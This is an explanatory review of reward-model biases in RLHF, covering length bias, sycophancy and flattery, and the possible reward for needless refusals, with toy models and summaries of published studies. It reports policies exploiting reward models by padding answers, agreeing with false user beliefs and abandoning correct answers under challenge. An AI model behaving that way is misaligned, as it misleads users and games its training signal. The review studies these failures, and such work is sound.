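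*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* develops this argument for answers that agree with a user's false belief. It describes sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. Its analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer. Real reward models have limited data and flexibility, so they may add their own errors to the raters' errors.

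Raters could favour answers that agree with the user because they seem supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a large preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results also fit the rater view better for sycophancy than for length, because their reward models preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did.

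If the rater view is right, people who judge a slice under the same conditions as the original labellers will make the same errors as the reward model, at about the same rate. Better raters will also help more than better training methods. Sharma and colleagues call for methods that go beyond the unaided judgement of non-experts, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests feedback based on explicit rules or supplied by other models. Other models may be poor substitutes, though, because LLM judges strongly preferred sycophantic answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

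To call the raters' choices errors, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on those choices. When an answer agrees with a false statement, the facts provide that standard. A standard for length is harder to find. If most users prefer a longer answer that contains no additional information, they aren't obviously wrong, and a developer who trains the reward model to prefer the shorter one is replacing their taste with his own.

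### The information view

A slice built on padding assumes that the added text has no value. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only a surface sign of other qualities. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers properties such as correctness and consistency that do not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which usually grows with length. They argue that evaluators prefer longer answers mainly for the extra information. If so, an answer that merely repeats itself should gain nothing.

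Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, add that the right length depends on the question. In their examples, a user who wants something explained as if to a five-year-old usually prefers a longer answer, while one who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. A reward model that has learned this difference is using length sensibly. Suppressing the effect of length on every prompt would remove this useful effect along with the harmful one. Bu and colleagues report that two existing corrections of this kind made a reward model less accurate at predicting human choices.

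On this view, a reward model's preference for longer answers should shrink or disappear when the added text is empty. In the toy model, if a designer replaces the added text with filler, the quality stays at 1.0 and the length at 3. A reward model with a length weight of 0.3 then scores the padded answer at 1.9 and the plain one at 1.3, a 65% preference for the padded answer. With a length weight of 0.05, the scores are 1.15 and 1.05, and the preference is 52%, close to indifference. The two reward models gave the same result on the original pair.

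Most of the evidence from Hu and colleagues concerns an LLM judge, and both papers deal with length. The argument extends fairly easily to refusals, because a reward model has to give credit for declining when that is the correct response. It extends less easily to flattery, since praise for the user rarely contains information about the question.

A designer can avoid judging the added text by using answers that people have already compared. This is how the *BiasReducer* slice meets the information view's main objection, because the person who chose the shorter answer had also seen whatever information the longer one contained.

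However, selecting pairs in this way can also make a useful clue look like a harmful bias. If people chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs of unequal length, and a slice is made from the other 40, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer is right on 60% of the full set and on none of the slice. A reward model that treats length as only a weak clue will also tend to do worse on the slice, even if the clue improves its accuracy on the full set. To tell a harmful bias from a useful clue, a developer also needs the results for the 60 pairs that the slice leaves out.

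### The optimisation view

The shortcut, rater and information views are about the cause of a failure. The optimisation view is about its consequences, so it is compatible with any of the other three. It starts from the observation that a slice tests a reward model on answers the slice's designer chose, while a policy in training writes its own.

In the toy model, the padded answer scores 0.4 points more than the plain one. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e⁴, or about 55. Suppose the policy can give only these two answers. If the starting model gives the padded answer 1% of the time, the optimised policy gives it 36% of the time. With the same reward model and slice result, a starting model that gives it 30% of the time leads to an optimised policy that gives it 96% of the time.

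The slice also covers only the amount of padding its designer chose. A policy might write a much longer answer, with a length of 10 and a quality of 0.5. A reward model with a length weight of 0.3 gives this rambling answer 3.5 points, against 1.3 for the plain answer. One with a length weight of 0.05 gives it 1.0, against 1.05 for the plain answer. Optimisation would push a policy towards rambling under the first reward model and away from it under the second, even though both get the same result on the slice.

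Lamparth and colleagues formalise this argument for reward models that a developer has corrected for one bias. Such a correction may work, shift the policy to a different bias, or lower the quality of the policy's answers. They prove that a test on fixed answers can give identical results in all three cases, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The cases in their proof differ only in the language model that optimisation starts from, and the test does not measure that model's behaviour.

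The proof covers corrected reward models, not every use of a slice, and it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Tests on fixed answers have predicted some effects of optimisation. In experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, best-of-N selection made agreement with the user more common on prompts where the reward model had scored agreeing answers above correcting ones, and less common where it had scored them lower. A slice may therefore predict whether optimisation will make one feature more or less common, but not by how much or what else will change.

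If the optimisation view is right, policies trained on reward models with equal slice scores will often behave differently, and ranking reward models by slice score will be a poor way to predict how their policies behave. The view would matter much less in practice if slice scores reliably predicted policies' behaviour across different starting models.

### Measurements that would separate the views

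The most direct additional measurement is to ask people to judge the same pairs. In the toy model, they choose the padded answer 45% of the time if the shortcut view is right, and 57% or 60% of the time under the other two explanations. About 100 independent judgements would usually be enough to tell 45% from 60%, but telling 57% from 60% would take well over a thousand. The raters should be the original labellers where possible, or people working under the same conditions. Otherwise, a gap between the raters and the reward model may reflect a difference between the raters and the original labellers.

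To decide between the rater and information views, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't rely on ordinary preferences. Experts could check whether the added text is correct, relevant and useful, which would show whether the padded answer's quality is nearer 0.8 or 1.3. The filler test also helps by showing whether the reward model rewards length alone. It can't show where that tendency came from, because the reward model prefers filler 65% of the time under both the shortcut and rater views.

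The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the raters give length a weight of 0.1 and training has increased it to 0.3 in the reward model. The raters would value both answers at 1.1 and choose the padded one 50% of the time, which is between the figures for the shortcut and rater views. In that case, better raters would remove only part of the bias. The mix of causes may differ between triggers, so a finding about length may not apply to flattery or refusals.

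None of these measurements tests the optimisation view. To test it, a developer has to use the reward model in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning and examine the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of those answers and features that the correction did not target, since a policy that stops padding its answers may start to exploit another feature. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models.

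### Five disputed questions

The views lead to different answers on five questions:

1. Do reward models reward length for its own sake, or because longer answers usually contain more? The shortcut and information views conflict most directly here.
2. Does a reward for flattery come from the raters' choices or from the way a reward model learns from them? The answer determines whether developers should change the raters or the training.
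3. Do reward models reward needless refusals? They might if raters favoured excessive caution, or if a reward model learned to credit refusals on dangerous prompts and then did the same on harmless ones.
4. Do slice scores predict what a trained policy does, and do verbosity, flattery and refusal templates cover the weaknesses it is likely to exploit? The optimisation view gives reasons to doubt both.
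5. Does removing one bias repair the reward model? On the shortcut view it should help, but on the information view it may discard useful evidence, and on the optimisation view the policy may turn to another bias.

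## Verbosity: is length rewarded for its own sake?

Researchers first noticed the length problem in trained policies, whose answers grew longer as their scores rose. Later studies tested reward models in ways that begin to show whether they reward length itself or what longer answers contain.

### Longer answers after training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in reinforcement learning came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes to rank answers to technical questions, and RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. After training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

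To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each band before and after training. The gain within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. But on WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, which left few bands to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

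Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counted tokens and gave the highest reward to answers of a set length. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. A bias toward length in the raters could explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than the token-counting policy's (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the set length. If so, a reward for length alone can still produce answers with more content, and a trained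 policy's answers don't show whether its reward model rewarded length or content.

The reward models' scores tracked length closely, with an average correlation of between 0.55 and 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt, depending on the dataset. The training labels showed a weaker preference for length, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also found that when a reward model ranked a training pair wrongly with high confidence, it had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

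They next discarded training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This reduced the correlation to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but it stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length and the features that usually accompany it. The smaller training set may account for some of the drop. Results were better on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and beat the ordinarily trained policy in 57% of comparisons.

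LLM judges caused similar trouble on public leaderboards. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took the baseline, a version of GPT-4, and asked it for as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. They then fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

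$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ converts a number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The θ terms are the general quality of model m and baseline b, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The middle term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. Setting the middle term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

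With this correction, the verbose and concise versions of GPT-4 had win rates of 51.6% and 41.9%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the rise was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people do. But the length term absorbs everything that changes with length, including added information, so the regression can't show why the judge preferred longer answers.

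### Crossing correctness with style

A test that varies correctness and style separately can show which one decides a comparison. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For general knowledge, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used automatic checks to choose one right answer and one wrong one.

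Each answer exists in three styles: a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), the same text without the formatting, and a short summary. A reward model compares every correct version with every incorrect one, for nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style, and easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct answer is more elaborate. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the benchmark's hard accuracy as covering those in which the correct answer has the simpler style.

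The table compares two imaginary reward models with three real ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: ignores style and is right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Imaginary: ignores correctness and always prefers the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
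| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, where the correct answer was plainer than the wrong one. Nemotron, with about 40 times as many parameters, did only somewhat better. SOLAR, however, was most accurate on these comparisons. Even in 2024, then, a preference for elaborate answers was common but not universal.

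A reward model can get a low hard score without a strong preference for length, because even a weak preference for style decides the comparison when the model can't detect the error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.19-point gain amounts to a preference of just 55%, but it was enough because the error had lowered the score by only 0.01. The Skywork model's hard accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics may have a similar cause, since the model had trouble recognising wrong solutions there, with an average accuracy of 60.6% over all nine comparisons.

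The hard comparisons also vary several features at once. The short versions are summaries, and in the general-knowledge part the correct ones average 40 tokens, while the detailed text they summarise averages 351. A long answer with one planted error may therefore contain many true statements that the short correct answer lacks. Other hard comparisons add Markdown formatting. The benchmark shows that elaborate presentation and extra detail can outweigh correctness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

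### Longer solutions to arithmetic problems

*One Bias After Another*, by a group at Stanford University, describes a narrower test of five reward models, most of them newer. Three come from Skywork's second series and share a training procedure, but they are built on different language models, one on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the others on Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older language model. The Llama-based Skywork model led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, when the group did its work.

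The prompts came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. They had the same model rewrite the correct attempt at two to three times its length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. The concise correct solutions average 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should rank the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one as often as it ranks the concise correct solution above it.

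| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct solution | Accuracy with verbose correct solution | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa's accuracy was at chance when the two solutions were about equally long, and much higher when the correct one was longer. Since it showed no ability to recognise correct reasoning in the equal-length pairs, the improvement probably came from the added text. A verbose incorrect solution would have tested this directly, but the set doesn't include one.

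The four newer models were much better at the task but became less accurate when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy dropped by 25 points, so in at least a quarter of the problems it penalised extra length more than a wrong answer, scoring the concise correct solution highest, the incorrect one next and the verbose correct one lowest.

*One Bias After Another* attributes this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. If so, this is overcorrection, where fixing a bias makes the reward model penalise good answers that have the feature it once favoured. The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't compare the same reward model with and without the curated data. The rewriting may also have contributed. The researchers checked the solutions for correctness before the Llama model lengthened them, so lower scores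 caused by any mistakes or confusing passages it introduced would look like a penalty for length. A 477-word solution to a grade-school problem may well be worse than a 171-word one, but ranking it below a wrong solution is clearly an error.

The same reward models behave differently on other sets of answers. The Stanford group had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of several hundred GSM8K problems and AlpacaEval prompts, and calculated the correlation between score and length for each prompt. They also calculated a single correlation across the answers in RewardBench 2.

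| Reward model | GSM8K, within each prompt | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | RewardBench 2, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.611 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.267 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.369 |

On GSM8K, the newer models' scores hardly varied with length, although the same models had given lower scores to the lengthened solutions. They may penalise only solutions that are unusually long for the problem. On AlpacaEval, where many prompts are open-ended, three of the four gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. All five correlations on RewardBench 2 are clearly positive, but they combine answers to different prompts, so they may reflect the prompts or the quality of the longer answers. A developer who looked only at RewardBench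 2 might try to suppress a preference for length in models that already penalise length on arithmetic.

The within-prompt figures for the newer models are also much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Newer reward models probably depend less on length, but the comparison exaggerates the change. Even the older DeBERTa model has a correlation of only 0.168 on AlpacaEval, so part of the difference must come from the prompts and answers.

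### Does information explain the preference?

Adding a separate reward for length to Hu and colleagues' split between desirability and information mass gives a simple formula for the difference in score between a long answer and a short one:

$$\Delta r = \Delta D + a\,\Delta I + b\,\Delta L$$

ΔD, ΔI and ΔL are the differences in desirability, information and length, and a and b are the reward model's weights on information and length. On the information view, b is close to zero. *One Bias After Another* accepts a similar division and describes length bias as more than a spurious correlation.

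Neither the reward gains on WebGPT nor the AlpacaEval win rates can show whether length is rewarded for its own sake, because information and length changed together in both. The GSM8K rewrites are a better test. They add explanation but keep the final answer fixed, so if a reward model rewarded information and ignored length, its score should stay the same or rise. The newer models' accuracy fell instead. Either these models penalized length, or the rewriting made the solutions worse in some other way.

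Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. That could account for some of the fall, because a child's arithmetic problem needs little explanation. It would justify scoring the verbose solution lower, but not lower than a wrong one.

The remaining evidence comes from rewrites intended to change only length. Reber and colleagues' double rewrites greatly reduced the apparent length bias of several reward models, which at least partly supports the information view. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, reward models still chose the longer answer nearly twice as often as people did. Some of those longer answers probably contained extra facts, but the human raters saw the same facts and usually chose the shorter answer. Extra information therefore can't easily explain the gap, unless the raters overlooked or undervalued it.

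These results make it unlikely that b is zero for every reward model. Its sign seems to differ between models, and its size is uncertain because few of the tests hold information constant.

The formula also shows how overcorrection can arise. Suppose 50 extra words normally come with information worth 0.3 points, and a reward model adds 0.1 points for the words themselves. A developer who sees scores rise by 0.4 points per 50 words may treat the whole increase as bias and subtract it.

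| Answer with 50 extra words | Score change before correction | Score change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words add the usual information | +0.4 | 0 |
| Words add nothing | +0.1 | −0.3 |

After the correction, an informative answer gets no credit for the information it adds. An answer that explains the same point at greater length loses 0.3 points and could then score below a short answer that contains an error. Subtracting only 0.1 points would have removed the reward for length and kept the reward for information, but the developer can't work out that figure from the correlation. This may be why the two length corrections that Bu and colleagues examined made a reward model worse at predicting human choices.

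### Answers without a checkable solution

The case for length bias is strongest on problems with known answers, because a reward model that prefers a wrong solution has made a mistake regardless of the solution's length. Much of what people ask chatbots has no known answer. When a user wants advice about a job offer, for example, it is often a matter of judgement whether another paragraph improves the reply. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the trade-off between length and quality is harder to measure in such cases.

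A more informative test would vary information and length independently. A designer could write four answers to each open-ended prompt, as in this example with invented scores.

| Version | Information | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Basic | 100 words | 1.0 |
| Filler | Basic | 200 words | 1.1 |
| Dense | Basic and additional | 100 words | 1.4 |
| Full | Basic and additional | 200 words | 1.5 |

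Comparing the plain and full versions would show a gain of 0.5 points for the longer answer. The other two versions show that 0.4 points of this gain come from information and 0.1 from length. RM-Bench also crosses two features, but its short versions leave information out, so it can't separate the effect of information from that of length.

Someone would have to check that the filler adds no claims and that the dense version keeps all the additional ones. The dense version may also be harder to read, which would justify a lower score. Filler makes an answer more tedious, so a good reward model should probably score the padded answer slightly below the plain one. People would have to compare the same four answers to determine the size of that penalty.

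To identify the individual pairs that a reward model gets wrong, the designer would need more raters per pair than most slices have. If 60% of people would prefer the plain version to the filler version in a pair, a majority of three raters would pick the plain one only about 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters would pick it about 85% of the time.

An automatic measure of content could reduce this work, but measuring relevance to the prompt is not enough, because an answer can stay on topic and still be uninformative or wrong. Lu and colleagues trained a scorer to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, reasoning that padding unrelated to the prompt should not help. On pairs that already had preference labels, it picked the preferred answer only about half the time.

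The prompts also have to include requests for both brief and thorough answers, and the designer should report results for the two groups separately. A reward model that added 0.2 points for filler on one group and subtracted 0.2 on the other would have an average length effect of zero, but a policy could still learn to pad its answers to half the prompts.

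## Flattery: do raters or training put it into the reward?

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, and researchers usually study several forms together. Raters may like one form and dislike another, so evidence that they reward agreement doesn't show that they reward praise.

### Praise, agreement and validation

In an invented example, a user writes, "I told my sister her wedding was a waste of money. I was only being honest, and most marriages end within five years anyway." A chatbot could praise the user ("You're clearly a very honest person"), agree with the false claim ("True, most marriages don't last five years") or validate the user's feelings ("It's understandable that you wanted to speak up"). Checking the facts shows whether the agreement is an error. Someone has to judge whether the praise and the validation are appropriate, because neither contains a checkable claim and a kind friend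 might offer either.

Most flattery tests measure agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues ran four tests on five assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues applied three existing benchmarks to newer open models.

| What the user does in the test | Used by | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Says they like or dislike a text, then asks for feedback on it | Sharma and colleagues | Praise or criticism that follows the user's opinion |
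| Disputes a correct answer | Both | Abandoning a correct answer |
| Suggests an answer to a factual question | Sharma and colleagues | Agreement with a claim |
| Attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet | Sharma and colleagues | Repeating a false claim without correcting it |
| Describes their views, then asks about a disputed topic | Yang and colleagues | Agreement on matters of opinion |
| Asks for advice or describes a quarrel | Yang and colleagues | Emotional validation, vague advice and acceptance of the user's framing |

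The 2023 assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it, and a wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%. None of these tests isolates praise of the user, though the feedback test comes closest by measuring praise of a text. The tests were run on finished assistants, so they don't show whether a reward model caused the failures.

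### What raters preferred

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a preference dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowd-workers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a formula to the crowd-workers' choices:

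$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on the same data had reached about 72%.

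No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A change of that size is enough to multiply the answer's odds by about 11 in optimisation with β at 0.1. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not the strongest in every version of the analysis. The crowd-workers also favoured truthful answers.

However, the formula treats agreement with true and false beliefs as the same feature. It also estimates the effect of agreement at a fixed level of truthfulness, so it doesn't show what raters choose when an answer must be wrong to agree with the user.

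Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast and an existing test of truthfulness, and GPT-4 generated the rest. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three answers to each prompt: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

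The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections included no explanation. The agreeing answers also had an advantage, since Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. Even the 45% figure could partly reflect a failure to recognize the misconceptions as false. The hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 itself rated as plausible, and its preference model may have made the same mistake.

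Five crowd-workers also compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging someone else's misconception, so when they chose the agreeing answer, it had probably persuaded them or they already believed the same thing. Expert raters or fact-checking tools would help when raters can't recognise a false claim, but would help less when raters recognise it and still prefer the more supportive answer.

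### Selecting answers with the Claude 2 preference model

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy, although every form should have increased if the model simply rewarded it. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N selection, with up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3. With more answers to choose from, the selected answers were less likely to adopt the user's wrong suggestions or repeat the wrong poet's name. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repetition of the wrong name and biased feedback both became more common.

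Optimising against the same preference model thus increased the behaviour in one experiment and reduced it in the other. The experiments used different starting models, prompts and optimisation methods, and Sharma and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They also note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The researchers also tested the same preference model with an exchange inserted before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection with this "non-sycophantic" version consistently returned less sycophantic answers than selection with the ordinary one. The raters and training were the same, so the preference model must have been able to detect some untruthful answers that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough.

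Sharma and colleagues also prompted Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best answer improved truthfulness overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, it still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers higher. The ideal scorer fails only when none of the answers is truthful, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

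### When optimisation amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divides the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. It then derives a condition on the raters' comparisons that determines whether optimisation will make agreement more common.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when e^(r/β), the factor by which optimisation reweights an answer with score r, is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for corrections. When β is large, optimisation is weak and the factor is close to 1 + r/β, so it is enough to compare average scores. If the reward model fits its raters perfectly, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, and the average advantage of agreeing answers is

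$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correction, both drawn from the starting model, and P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If B is positive, weak optimisation makes agreement more common, and if B is negative, it makes agreement rarer. The effect is small if the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects.

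B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few large losses can outweigh many small wins. In this invented example, a policy gives three kinds of answer to a user with a false belief.

| Answer | Starting probability | How often raters choose it over a correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 50% | – | 0 |
| Tactful agreement | 37.5% | 70% | +0.85 |
| Gushing agreement | 12.5% | 2% | −3.89 |

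Three-quarters of the agreeing answers are tactful and score 0.85, and the rest are gushing and score −3.89, so agreement beats correction in 53% of comparisons. But the average score of agreeing answers is 0.75 × 0.85 − 0.25 × 3.89, or about −0.34. B is therefore negative, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. With β at 10, the policy agrees 49.6% of the time instead of 50%.

However, the policy agrees 64% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1. Stronger optimisation has almost eliminated the gushing answers, and the tactful ones score higher than corrections. The average score gap alone would have predicted the wrong direction for these policies, so the slice's designer should also compare the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

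The derivation also covers reward models that fit the raters imperfectly, where training can add its own error. Suppose every preference lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predicted probabilities are wrong by five percentage points on average. The theorem then guarantees that the reward model favours agreement only if B exceeds 0.05/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.56, which would require raters to choose agreement about 64% of the time. By the same reasoning, a reward model with errors of this size could favour agreement even if its raters slightly preferred corrections.

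*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the rates were similar for all three reward models. The experiment included no human judgements of the same answers, so it can't show whether the reward models inherited their preference for agreement on those prompts from raters or acquired it in training.

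### True claims and false ones

Raters who prefer an answer that agrees with the user may be choosing it because it is correct, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates preferences by whether the user's claim was valid, and defines sycophancy as agreement that the situation does not justify.

The study examined three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public using the site, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assessed the user's claims and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks of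 this grading procedure, the judge agreed with humans on whether an answer was sycophantic about 92% and 93% of the time.

The main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive margin means people tended to prefer agreement.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
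|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

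The overall margins are small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of the larger margins are for valid claims, where the agreeable answer was also accurate.

In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment it was slightly negative for invalid moral claims. These results weaken the idea that raters reward agreement whether or not the user is right. But Chatbot Arena had its largest margin, 23.4 points, on invalid moral claims, the opposite of what we would expect if raters preferred agreement only when the user was right. Votes like these could teach a reward model to side with a user who has behaved badly.

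The figures for individual categories are less certain than the overall ones. Each category has more than 100 pairs, but the margin of error would be about 14 points for a category with just over 100 pairs, half of them ties. The small negative values in Community Alignment may therefore be noise. The pairs also come from ordinary conversations, so the more agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or better written.

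A reward model could learn to favour false agreement even if its raters never reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward validation, but the model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are true, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons when the claim is true but only 45% when it is false. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will fit these choices best by preferring agreement 57% of the time in both cases. It will then favour agreement with false claims even though its raters favoured correcting them. The model would have learned this shortcut in training, and fixing it would require more examples of users being wrong rather than better raters.

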